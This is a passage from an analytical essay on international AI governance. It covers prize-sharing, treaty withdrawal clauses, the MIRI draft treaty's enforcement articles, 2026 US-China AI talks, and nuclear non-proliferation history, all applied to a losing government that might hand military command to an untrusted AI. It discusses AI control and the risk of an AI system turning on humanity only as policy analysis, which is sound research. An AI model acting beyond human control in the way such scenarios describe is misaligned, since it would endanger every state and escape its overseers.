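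He also sees that a court could not collect from a ruined state, which would be as judgment-proof as Shavell's chemical contractor, so he wants the money handed over in advance. A government can demand that of a company, but states have no regulator above them, so somebody would have to persuade a great power to leave a fortune with a custodian it could not overrule. Even then, the risk of losing the money might not restrain it. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, and Russia went on fighting in Ukraine.

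A bigger difficulty is that liability works only if a state that holds back can enjoy the money it saves. Leaders who expect a rival to take over their country expect to lose their deposit too, so the deposit, like the catastrophe, no longer affects their choice. Tan accepts that a state in this position might rationally forfeit the money in return for dominance.

His other remedy is a treaty that obliges the winner to share part of its gains. This directly addresses the fear of second place, but the share has to be large. In the example, giving the follower a quarter of the AI's value raises the race threshold only from 20 to 40. Raising it to the level that is best for both states requires a share of about 45 percent when the loss from the catastrophe is 100, and 49.5 percent when it is 1,000.

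The winner would also have to keep its promise to share, and a state strong enough to take everything could also break the treaty. A weaker winner's promise would be easier to believe, but the loser would need it less. States could avoid some of this problem by sharing earlier, for example by giving each other access to their systems during development, though each would then be helping its rival to race.

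Tan would combine prize-sharing with inspections. A state that can see its rival is years from success has no need to hurry. But near the end of the race, a lagging state could learn from inspections that it is about to lose, and it might then deploy an unsafe system in desperation. If it expected no share of the prize, it would have little reason to hold back.

A state can also make second place more bearable without relying on anyone's promise. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster, whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. That would include ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. In the table, when the catastrophe is a loss of 1,000, removing the loss from coming second cuts the trust a state needs in its rival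 from 35 percent to 2 percent. But such defences might not reassure the rival, since they would also protect a state that intended to race.

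## What treaties and AI rules can do to a state that believes its survival is at stake

Governments that negotiate a treaty know that one of them may later see its promise as a danger to its existence, and they often include a way out. In arms control treaties, the way out is usually a supreme-interests clause, which lets a state withdraw when extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 has one, and the United States and the Soviet Union put a similar clause into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. To leave the NPT, a state must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events that led to its decision. The state itself decides whether its supreme interests are in danger.

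The withdrawal clause in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made the treaty easier to sign, because few governments would renounce nuclear weapons for ever without knowing what their neighbours might do. It also lets a state leave openly, which gives the others three months to respond. But a state has most reason to want a nuclear weapon when it fears for its survival, and that is when the clause lets it leave.

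### North Korea's exit and the sanctions that followed

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. Early in 1993 international inspectors suspected it of hiding how much plutonium it had made and asked to see two more sites. In March North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, citing the inspectors' demand and a joint exercise by American and South Korean forces, which it called preparation for nuclear war. In June, one day before the notice ran out, it suspended its withdrawal, just after the United States agreed to a joint statement that included assurances against the threat or use of force. The following year North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

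This arrangement broke down in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and cut off the oil. On 10 January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal, claiming that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had served the rest in 1993. The other members have never agreed whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The American assurance had helped delay its exit by more than nine years, although North Korea seems to have used part of that time to look for a second route to the bomb.

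The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test and tightened them after each later test. The early rounds covered arms, luxury goods and money connected to the weapons programmes. In 2016 and 2017 the Council went much further, banning exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and limiting oil imports. China, which buys almost everything North Korea sells, cut its imports from the country by nearly 90 percent in 2018. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by about 4 percent that year.

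North Korea kept its weapons, but sanctions gave it a reason to bargain over part of its nuclear programme. In Hanoi in February 2019 its leader, Kim Jong Un, offered to dismantle the main nuclear complex at Yongbyon if the United States lifted the most damaging sanctions. President Donald Trump wanted more, and the talks collapsed. Nothing suggests that Kim would have given up the bombs he already had. In 2020 his government closed the border to keep out covid-19, and trade with China fell by about 80 percent in a year, a steeper drop than the sanctions had caused. Because the government is willing to do this to its own economy, it has less to fear from an embargo than most.

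States also find ways around sanctions. UN investigators looked into suspected North Korean cyberattacks that had stolen about $3 billion between 2017 and 2023. In March 2024 Russia, which had begun buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate.

Sanctions may still have achieved more than the North Korean case suggests. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that sanctions mostly work before anyone imposes them. Governments that depend on the United States expect sanctions and don't start a weapons programme, so those that do start one tend to be governments that sanctions can't hurt much.

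North Korea's leaders seem to have believed that disarming would ruin them, and they weighed that against poverty that fell mostly on other people. If years of trade bans could not outweigh that fear in leaders who weren't facing defeat in a war, such bans would have even less effect on a government with an enemy army approaching its capital.

### Leaving the landmine ban before a war

The 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, has stricter withdrawal rules. A state must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice expires, its withdrawal doesn't take effect until the war ends. This stops a government from leaving legally during a war, when it would most like to lay mines.

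In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, and all had left by the end of February 2026. All five border Russia and said their security had worsened since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. None was at war, and all belonged to NATO. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty.

Ukraine couldn't leave the convention because it was at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention's operation. Several other members objected that the convention has no provision for suspension, but none imposed a penalty. The rule against leaving in wartime did not keep the one country it applied to bound by the convention, and it gave nearby countries a reason to leave while they still could.

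An AI treaty with the same rule might lose members in the same way. But threatened states that leave early still have a great deal to lose, so a threat of punishment can influence them. The five countries faced no threat of punishment. Their allies largely sympathised, and the extra mines would mostly endanger people in their own border areas. Other states would have more reason to object if a frightened neighbour left a treaty on untrusted AI.

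### The court's opinion on survival

In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, answered the General Assembly's question about whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges found that using them would generally break the law of war, but could not say whether it would be unlawful in an "extreme circumstance of self-defence" that put a state's survival at stake. They split seven to seven on this answer, and the court's president decided it with his casting vote.

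Judges dissented for opposite reasons. Rosalyn Higgins objected that the court's answer left open whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in breach of humanitarian law, something no nuclear power had claimed before the court. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, thought that using nuclear weapons could be lawful in some cases. He cited James Baker's warnings to Iraq in 1991 as a threat that had worked, although later evidence from Saddam Hussein's recordings makes this doubtful.

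The opinion is advisory and binds nobody, but lawyers for a government losing a war could use it to argue that if the law can't rule out nuclear weapons for a state facing extinction, it can hardly rule out an AI whose loyalty is merely unproven. There are two good replies. First, the judges were describing the law at a time when no treaty banned every state from using nuclear weapons. Second, a specific ban on handing command to untrusted AI would settle the question for the states that joined it.

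The other reply comes from the general rules on when states may break their obligations, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001. A state may plead necessity if a breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The plea fails if the breach seriously harms an essential interest of other states, or if the state helped cause its own predicament. Giving control of an army to an AI system that might turn on everyone would probably fail on the first ground, and a government that started the war would fail on the second.

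Leaders who expect to die before a court hears their case have little reason to care about the verdict, but the generals, officials and allied governments whose help they need may care more.

### The AI rules that exist at the end of 2026

No treaty stops a government from giving an AI system control of its army. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, leaves out national defence. Two months later, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they created no way to check that either country does so.

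Trump and Xi have since gone a little further, agreeing at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold formal talks on governing AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they also agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "Super Intelligence" is only Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

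Neither arrangement has any means of enforcement or verification, so *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misreading each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted at the time that the two governments had not made clear which incidents would qualify. The analyst Paul Triolo told the US government broadcaster Voice of America that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first need to require their own companies to report such events.

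The channel could help a government that is desperate because it wrongly believes its rival is about to attack, or about to deploy a system that would end its independence. A quick explanation might calm it. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the aim of the dialogue as preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel would not help a government that correctly believes it is losing a war.

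Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said on television that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both this account and that of the Chinese state news agency, which said only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. VOA reported that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, even though the American, Chinese and Russian leaders signed up to a written declaration at the same summit that a nuclear war must never be fought, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

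If Bessent's account is accurate, this is the nearest that great powers have come to a rule against handing command to a machine. But neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it or which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is also unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike, as Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, points out. Under the looser reading, a losing government could claim to obey the rule by keeping one officer at a screen to approve whatever the system proposed, even though nobody could overrule the system in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines in much this way.

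The understanding also covers only the United States and China, which are among the countries least likely to face occupation. It does not apply to a smaller country that is losing a war and can buy or copy a capable AI system.

In early December, six American technology companies promised the White House that they would adopt minimum internal controls by the end of January 2027 and hire outside auditors, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a Russian state media report. These pledges apply to companies and do not restrict what an army may do with a model. It also emerged in early December that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes the G20 countries will agree on an AI safety pact in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek article based on Politico's reporting, adds that few people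 know what the pact would contain. Trump, whose agreement Burnham would need, has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

### How the MIRI draft would enforce a ban

Proposals are the only guide to what enforcement might involve. One of the most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. It contains the full text of a draft treaty, with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned superintelligence and limited the chips and training that could produce it, and they would be the first members of the Executive Council that ran the treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that the political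 will for this does not yet exist.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers only part of the losing government's choice. It forbids states to develop or deploy superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. A government that put a weaker, legally trained system in command of its army might not break the treaty. Scher and colleagues write that controlling how states use finished models would take more invasive measures than controlling training, and they want to stop development before any finished model is that dangerous. A treaty against such handovers would still need enforcement articles similar to theirs.

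Under Article XI, a state that suspects another of cheating raises its concern directly with that state, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that fails, the Executive Council can investigate. Inspectors can demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if all the council's members agree. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

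Under Article XII, these actions include sabotage by hacking, seizing large clusters of AI chips, and military strikes to destroy AI hardware. The commentary mentions narrowly targeted air strikes. Any member may act against a state, even one that never joined, if it has credible evidence that the state is building or deploying superintelligence or imminently intends to. Except in emergencies, the member should first try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

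The same article limits what an attacker may do. A member may not use a Protective Action as a pretext for regime change, taking territory or seizing resources. It must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and must stop once the coalition verifies that the threat has gone. The council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise a member that abused the power.

| Measure in the draft | Kind of measure | Effect on a losing government |
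|---|---|---|
| Sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans | Punishment | Almost none |
| More monitoring and inspections | Deterrence by denial, because cheating is more likely to fail | Some, while inspectors can still reach the sites |
| Making the state give up AI hardware | Denial of capability | Strong if the hardware has gone, none if the state refuses |
| Sabotage, seizure or bombing of AI hardware | Denial of capability, and deterrence by denial if the state expects it | Strong if it comes in time |
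| Ban on regime change, and a duty to stop | Assurance | Weak, because it doesn't bind the enemy in the existing war |
| Supervised use of AI chips for members | Assurance | Weak, because the leaders don't expect to be there to use them |

Sanctions fail against such a state for the same reason they fail against North Korea, and they fail more completely. A visa ban means little to a president who expects to be in prison within months, and the war has probably already ended most of his country's trade.

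The attacks on hardware have a much better chance. Let d be the chance that other states disable the AI system before it can turn the war around. With a chance of success q if nobody interferes, the gamble is worth

100 × q × (1 − d)

This calculation has the same form as the one for punishing a government that has already won. For leaders with a baseline of 2 and a system with a 10 percent chance of success, d again has to reach 80 percent. But 80 percent is easier to reach with an attack, because the attack comes when the government is at its weakest, while punishment would have to come after its system had won the war. And if the leaders gamble anyway, perhaps because they underestimate the attackers, the attack still stops them four times out of five.

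Attacks on hardware also reduce what an enemy must offer for peace. If a state's system has a 50 percent chance of success, the enemy would have to offer terms worth more than 50. If other states have an 80 percent chance of disabling the system first, the gamble is worth 10, and terms that spare the leaders' lives might be enough.

Several things would lower d in practice. A member would have to notice a coming handover, which is harder to see from outside than a large training run. It would also have to find every copy of the system, which a small country might run on hardware spread among ordinary data centres or rented abroad. Trying sanctions first would give the government weeks to finish its preparations. And few governments would dare to bomb a state with nuclear weapons.

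The threat of an attack can also push the government to use its AI system sooner. Undecided leaders who learn that the system may be destroyed within days can no longer wait to see how the war develops. If they think their baseline is near zero, they would hand over command to it immediately. A member that intends to attack therefore does better to strike with little warning, but Article XII makes force a last resort, and the steps that must come first would all alert the target. The emergency exception helps only if members recognise the emergency in time.

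If the enemy is also a member of the treaty, Article XII would give it a lawful reason to bomb the losing government's data centres, which it would already want to do. The council would review the attack afterwards, perhaps after the war. The losing government would find it hard to tell a Protective Action from the rest of the enemy's campaign, so it would have no reason to trust the limits on such an action.

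### The promise not to overthrow a government

The ban on regime change is the clearest assurance in the draft treaty, and it follows a sensible principle. Reid Pauly found that Libya and Iran made concessions when their opponents separated the nuclear question from other disputes. The promise could matter a great deal to a secure state that is cheating on the treaty, because its government would otherwise expect to lose its chips and then be removed from power.

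Scher and colleagues cite Operation Desert Fox, the four-day American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998, as a precedent for Protective Actions, but it is not an encouraging one. Its declared purpose was to reduce Iraq's ability to make weapons of mass destruction. Two months earlier, however, President Bill Clinton had signed a law that made it American policy to support removing Saddam Hussein, and some of the bombs hit the forces that protected him. Saddam had good reason to doubt that the attackers wanted only to destroy his weapons. The requirement to publish a list of targets and conditions for stopping would make a breach easier to see and might embarrass the attacker, but it couldn't protect a government that had already fallen.

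The promise has a more basic fault for the losing government, because the government's ruin comes from someone other than the coalition. Even if the coalition kept its word, destroyed the AI hardware and went home, the enemy's army would arrive the next week, and the government's baseline would still be 2.

### Leaving the treaty and giving up the chips

Article XV of the MIRI draft keeps the NPT's supreme-interests clause in nearly the same words. A state still decides for itself whether its supreme interests are at stake, but it must give 12 months' notice of withdrawal instead of three. During those months, it must move all large clusters of AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips out of its territory and into the coalition's control, or make them permanently unusable. A cluster is large if it exceeds the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Sixteen H100s would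 have cost about $500,000 in 2025. After withdrawing, the state can still face Protective Actions if it tries to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues admit that this goes beyond the withdrawal provisions they could readily find in older treaties. A partial precedent dates from 2009, when the Security Council encouraged states that export nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand it back if the buyer abandoned its inspection agreement. This came too late to affect North Korea, which kept everything it had.

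The article removes the usual benefit of leaving a treaty. North Korea left the NPT so that it could build nuclear weapons without breaking a treaty, but a state that left this one would give up the thing it wanted to use. That should discourage countries like Finland or Poland, which are at peace but worried. Such a country still has a lot to lose from sanctions and air strikes, and a year gives its allies time to talk to it. Since threatened countries tend to leave treaties before a war starts, the article could prevent some of the cases that would be hardest to handle later.

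A desperate state would almost certainly not comply. If its leaders keep the chips and hand over command, the gamble is worth 10 to them. If they give notice and surrender the chips, they are left with their baseline of 2, the same as if they had stayed in the treaty, so they gain nothing by leaving legally. They would break the treaty without withdrawing, or give notice only to buy time while they prepared. They don't have 12 months to wait in any case. Even North Korea, which wasn't losing a war, claimed it needed to give only one day's notice.

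Scher and colleagues concede that the consequences of leaving the NPT were not enough to stop North Korea. They mention stronger arrangements, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut off each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft. Without such an arrangement, removing hardware from a state that leaves depends on that state's cooperation or on other states' willingness to take it by force.

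A threatened state would have more reason to stay in a treaty if membership brought it help. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the MIRI draft borrows much of its procedure, lets a member that is attacked or threatened with chemical weapons ask the others for assistance, such as protective equipment and medical treatment. The draft's enforcement and withdrawal articles contain nothing similar. If a government told the council that its supreme interests were in danger, the council could press that government's enemy for a ceasefire or send peacekeepers, in addition to sending people to collect the chips. That would improve the prospects of a country threatened by a middling power. It would do much less for one threatened by the United States or China, because those two would run the council.

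## Denying the means: what the nuclear record shows

The losing government won't give up its chips voluntarily, so other states can be sure of stopping it only by preventing it from ever getting the AI system. Convincing its leaders that they probably won't get one is not enough.

Suppose the leaders can try to buy or steal a system, but other states have cut the chance of success to 1 percent. The leaders keep their baseline of 2 if the attempt fails and get a gamble worth 10 if it works. Trying is therefore worth 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.08, slightly more than not trying. Trying would still be better at one chance in a million, because a failed attempt leaves them no worse off.

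Other states could threaten to punish failed attempts. Leaders with a baseline of 2 still have that much to lose, so if failure were certain to bring ruinous punishment, they would try only when their chance of getting the system was above 20 percent. But the punishment would have to reach them before their enemy did. Leaders already at the floor, the worst outcome they can suffer, would try however small their chance of success.

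A secure state with a baseline of 70 wouldn't use the system even if it were free, so it has no reason to look for gaps in the controls, but the losing government will search for them all. If ten foreign suppliers could each provide the system, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of refusing, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will agree. If each has a 99 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one agrees is still almost 10 percent. Imperfect controls are worth having because they stop some attempts even when they discourage nobody. But if a single success could harm every country, the controls have to stop nearly every attempt.

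Denial also has to be in place before the crisis. While a government's prospects are good, it may accept inspections or agree not to buy certain equipment, because it gives up little. Once it is losing a war, other states would have to take the equipment by force. But a control that only slows the government down works as well as one that stops it, provided the delay outlasts the war.

### How states try to keep the bomb scarce

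States have more experience denying each other nuclear weapons than anything comparable. Every nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. States usually enrich it in gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant has to extract it from the used fuel.

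Countries that have nuclear technology restrict who can buy it. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and the main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what to withhold. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency, sends inspectors to check that governments haven't diverted nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors can't stop a government from taking the material, but they can alert other states in time to act. States have also sabotaged nuclear equipment and bombed it, although the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes attacks on nuclear facilities as relatively rare.

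### Whether foreign help makes a difference

If withholding technology works, states that receive it should get the bomb more often. Matthew Kroenig tested this in *Importing the Bomb* (2009) with data on every state from 1945 to 2000. He counted aid as sensitive if a supplier helped design or build a weapon, provided a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He estimated how such aid changed a state's chance of acquiring a bomb in a given year, allowing for the state's wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances.

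Sensitive help raised the risk by 711 percent, to about eight times its level without that help. Among the 18 states with a weapons programme in Kroenig's data, the increase was 338 percent. When Kroenig compared states that had received help with the most similar states that hadn't, the estimate rose above 1,200 percent. Industrial capacity made a bigger difference than foreign help.

These percentages are less precise than they look, because only nine states acquired the bomb in those years. Three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. Kroenig's result held when he removed each of the three in turn, but his comparison can't fully rule out that suppliers picked the states that most wanted a bomb. He also attributes Egypt's failure to a lack of substantial help, although his own list includes French help to Egypt with reprocessing in 1980.

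Fuhrmann found a similar effect for civilian help in a separate 2009 study. He analysed more than 2,000 nuclear cooperation agreements that states signed between 1950 and 2000, covering areas such as reactors and training. States that received this help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, particularly if they faced security threats.

Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), found instead that states with nuclear energy programmes were no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. These programmes attract monitoring that can expose weapons work, and they make a state more vulnerable to sanctions. The two men may disagree partly because they measured different things, since many states that sign cooperation agreements never build a power station. But the restraint Miller describes depends on a government wanting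 to keep its foreign contracts. A government facing ruin would no longer care about those contracts but would still have its engineers.

Even with help, a bomb takes longer to make than most wars last. By Kroenig's dates, China tested its first weapon six years after Soviet assistance began, and Israel assembled one eight years after French assistance began. A government that started from nothing when its army collapsed could not finish one in time. The danger comes from governments that have done most of the work before a crisis, and other states may notice too late. The United States strongly opposed an Israeli bomb, but Kroenig writes that it had few options left by the time its intelligence agencies understood how far Israel had got.

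### Pakistan

Pakistan's leaders accepted heavy sacrifices for their bomb. In 1971 Pakistan lost a war with India, and East Pakistan became Bangladesh. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto took power after the defeat and launched a weapons programme within weeks. He had said in 1965 that if India built a bomb, Pakistanis would eat grass or go hungry to get one of their own.

Other states tried to deny Pakistan the means. Under American pressure, France backed out of a contract to build it a reprocessing plant in 1978. By then A. Q. Khan had taken home centrifuge designs he had access to through his job at a Dutch engineering company, and the names of firms that made the parts. Pakistan bought much of what it needed from European companies. Kroenig records that China then supplied highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design between 1981 and 1986, and that Chinese technicians stayed until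 the enrichment plant was fully working. He dates Pakistan's first bomb to 1990, though other accounts put it a few years earlier.

The United States cut off most aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of its uranium enrichment work. Two years later it offered Pakistan $3.2 billion because it needed help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. It cut off aid again in 1990, after the Soviet army had left. In May 1998 India tested nuclear weapons, and Pakistan did the same within weeks, although President Bill Clinton had telephoned repeatedly to urge it not to. Pakistan's government knew that more sanctions would follow and that it had little foreign currency to withstand them. The United States lifted most of these sanctions after the attacks of September 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help again.

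Pakistan's leaders, like North Korea's, put up with years of sanctions without facing imminent ruin. They feared another defeat like the one in 1971 and believed a bomb would prevent it.

The supply controls on Pakistan failed largely because China also saw India as an enemy. In separate research, Kroenig found that states are more likely to give sensitive nuclear help to a country with which they share an enemy. A government losing a war may well have an ally that shares its enemy, and that ally would be the supplier least willing to join an embargo. One failure can also cause others, as when Pakistani technology reached Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1987 and 2002.

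### The centrifuge has become easier to make

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer who had advised the US State Department, argues that nearly every state could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. Previously secret American and British government studies support this view. Kemp also considers a hidden centrifuge plant extremely hard to detect.

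In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said he had examined 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that the technological barrier was real but gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), fourteen countries obtained centrifuges with few engineers and modest equipment, and Kemp thinks many of today's developing countries could do the same. The design has stayed the same while ordinary machine tools have improved.

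A state with a working centrifuge must still build many more, keep them running, obtain uranium and design a weapon before it has a bomb. Kemp accepts that export controls limit access to better centrifuges and to other routes to a bomb. They can also add to the difficulties of a government that runs research badly, as he thinks Libya's did. His findings are compatible with Kroenig's, because foreign help can speed up a programme even if a state could manage without it. That speed might matter more to leaders with little time.

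Most of the countries that Kemp studied, including Italy and Sweden, never built nuclear weapons although they could have. Supply controls can't explain their restraint, but fear of sanctions may explain some of it. Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions work mostly as a threat, before anyone imposes them. His argument applies from the late 1970s, when American legislation made the threat credible. Pakistan had begun its programme earlier, in 1972.

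The threat of sanctions therefore reduces the number of governments that controls have to stop. Kemp's list of the difficult cases that remain includes North Korea, Iran and states "for which their existence is at stake". He recommends that other countries reduce the threats that make such states want a bomb. That could work for a state that fears its neighbour, but only if other countries acted before the neighbour invaded.

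### Bombing a reactor

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it had started operating. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, found that Iraq had no covert weapons programme before the raid and that the raid triggered one. The raid also forced Iraqi engineers to use a harder and slower method, but despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later. Many people have nonetheless cited the raid as proof that a single strike can stop a weapons programme.

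In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Dan Reiter doubts that the raid gained much time, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Neither scholar can know what Saddam Hussein would have done if the reactor had survived. He had been at war with Iran for nine months by the time of the raid, and might have ordered a bomb even without it.

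The new programme was also harder to find. Iraq tried centrifuges, lasers and chemical methods before settling on electromagnetic separation, a technique American engineers had used in the 1940s. Western intelligence agencies missed most of this work. It ended only after Iraq lost the war over Kuwait in 1991, when inspectors acting for the UN Security Council found and destroyed the equipment.

Israel's other raid on a reactor had a better outcome. In September 2007 its aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor. Syria denied that it was a reactor and never rebuilt it. President Bashar al-Assad later lost control of much of the country, and in 2014 the Islamic State seized most of the province that contained the site. Nobody can know whether Syria would have had a bomb by then. But the raid took away the means to build one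 years before Assad was in trouble, when he still had enough to lose that he chose not to retaliate.

### Stuxnet

Sabotage can delay a programme without giving its owner an obvious attacker to blame. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, infected the industrial controllers at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, and changed the speed of the centrifuges while operators saw normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it.

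In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran removed about 1,000 of its 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz, and outside analysts think the Stuxnet worm had probably damaged them. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the evidence of serious damage was inconclusive and that Iran's ability to enrich uranium had increased during that period. The worm's effect is hard to measure because early centrifuges also broke down often for other reasons.

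If Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program by a year or so, it could do so only because the attackers kept the worm secret. Once Iranian engineers knew about it, they could clean their computers and watch for another. Sabotage is therefore an unreliable way to stop a government in its last months, unless someone has prepared an attack for that moment and kept it hidden.

### The strikes on Iran

The largest use of force against a nuclear programme began on 13 June 2025, when Israel started bombing Iran. On 22 June the United States joined, attacking enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. In a leaked early assessment, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the American strikes had delayed the programme by a few months, while other American officials later put the delay at about two years. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began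 a second, longer war and hit nuclear sites again.

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants. But before it began, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Reaching that level takes almost all the work needed to reach 90 percent. Iran might still have enough of this uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). A small, hidden plant could do that processing, so Kemp's warning that such plants are hard to find matters more once a state has this material.

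In a confidential report in November 2026, the IAEA told its members that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, 2026). Its head, Rafael Grossi, had said in June that most people thought the highly enriched uranium was still near Isfahan, but his inspectors had not been able to check. They also did not know the location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared there, which they had planned to visit on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began.

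Before that day, inspectors had visited Iran's nuclear sites almost daily. By November 2026 the only important one they could enter was the Bushehr power station, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026), and more than 8,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium was unaccounted for. Iran told the agency that it would not discuss resuming inspections while President Donald Trump kept threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. This may have been an excuse, but a government that expects more bombing has an obvious reason not to show inspectors where its uranium is.

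Perry World House (2026), a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, judged that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's facilities and make it negotiate away its programme had not yet succeeded. That is a fair verdict on the stated aims, but the strikes did destroy most of Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium, which would take time to replace. Outsiders can't say how much time, because the bombing also left them without the inspectors who could have told them.

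### Whether force creates the desperation it is meant to contain

The strongest argument against bombing a nuclear programme is that an attack gives the government more reason to want the weapon. Suppose a government values its current position at 30, on a scale where ruin is 0 and permanent safety is 100. It thinks building a bomb has a 20 percent chance of making it permanently safe and will otherwise end in ruin, so it does better not to build one. A strike then halves the programme's chance of success to 10 percent, but also convinces the leaders that their enemies intend to overthrow them, so the value of their position without a bomb falls to 5. Building the bomb is now worth twice as much to them as giving up. If that value had fallen only to 15, they would have done better to give up.

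Whether a strike deters another attempt therefore depends on how it affects the leaders' prospects as well as their equipment. Braut-Hegghammer's account of Osirak fits the first version of the example, although Saddam was probably never as pessimistic as the example's leaders. The 2007 strike on Syria fits the second version. Israel kept quiet about the raid and made no demands, so Assad had little reason to think it was the start of a war against him.

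This objection is weaker when a government already has nothing left to lose, because bombing can't make it more desperate. Bombing might still hurry its leaders into using whatever weapons survive. So force is less likely to backfire against leaders whom nobody could have deterred than against leaders who would have accepted a credible offer of survival.

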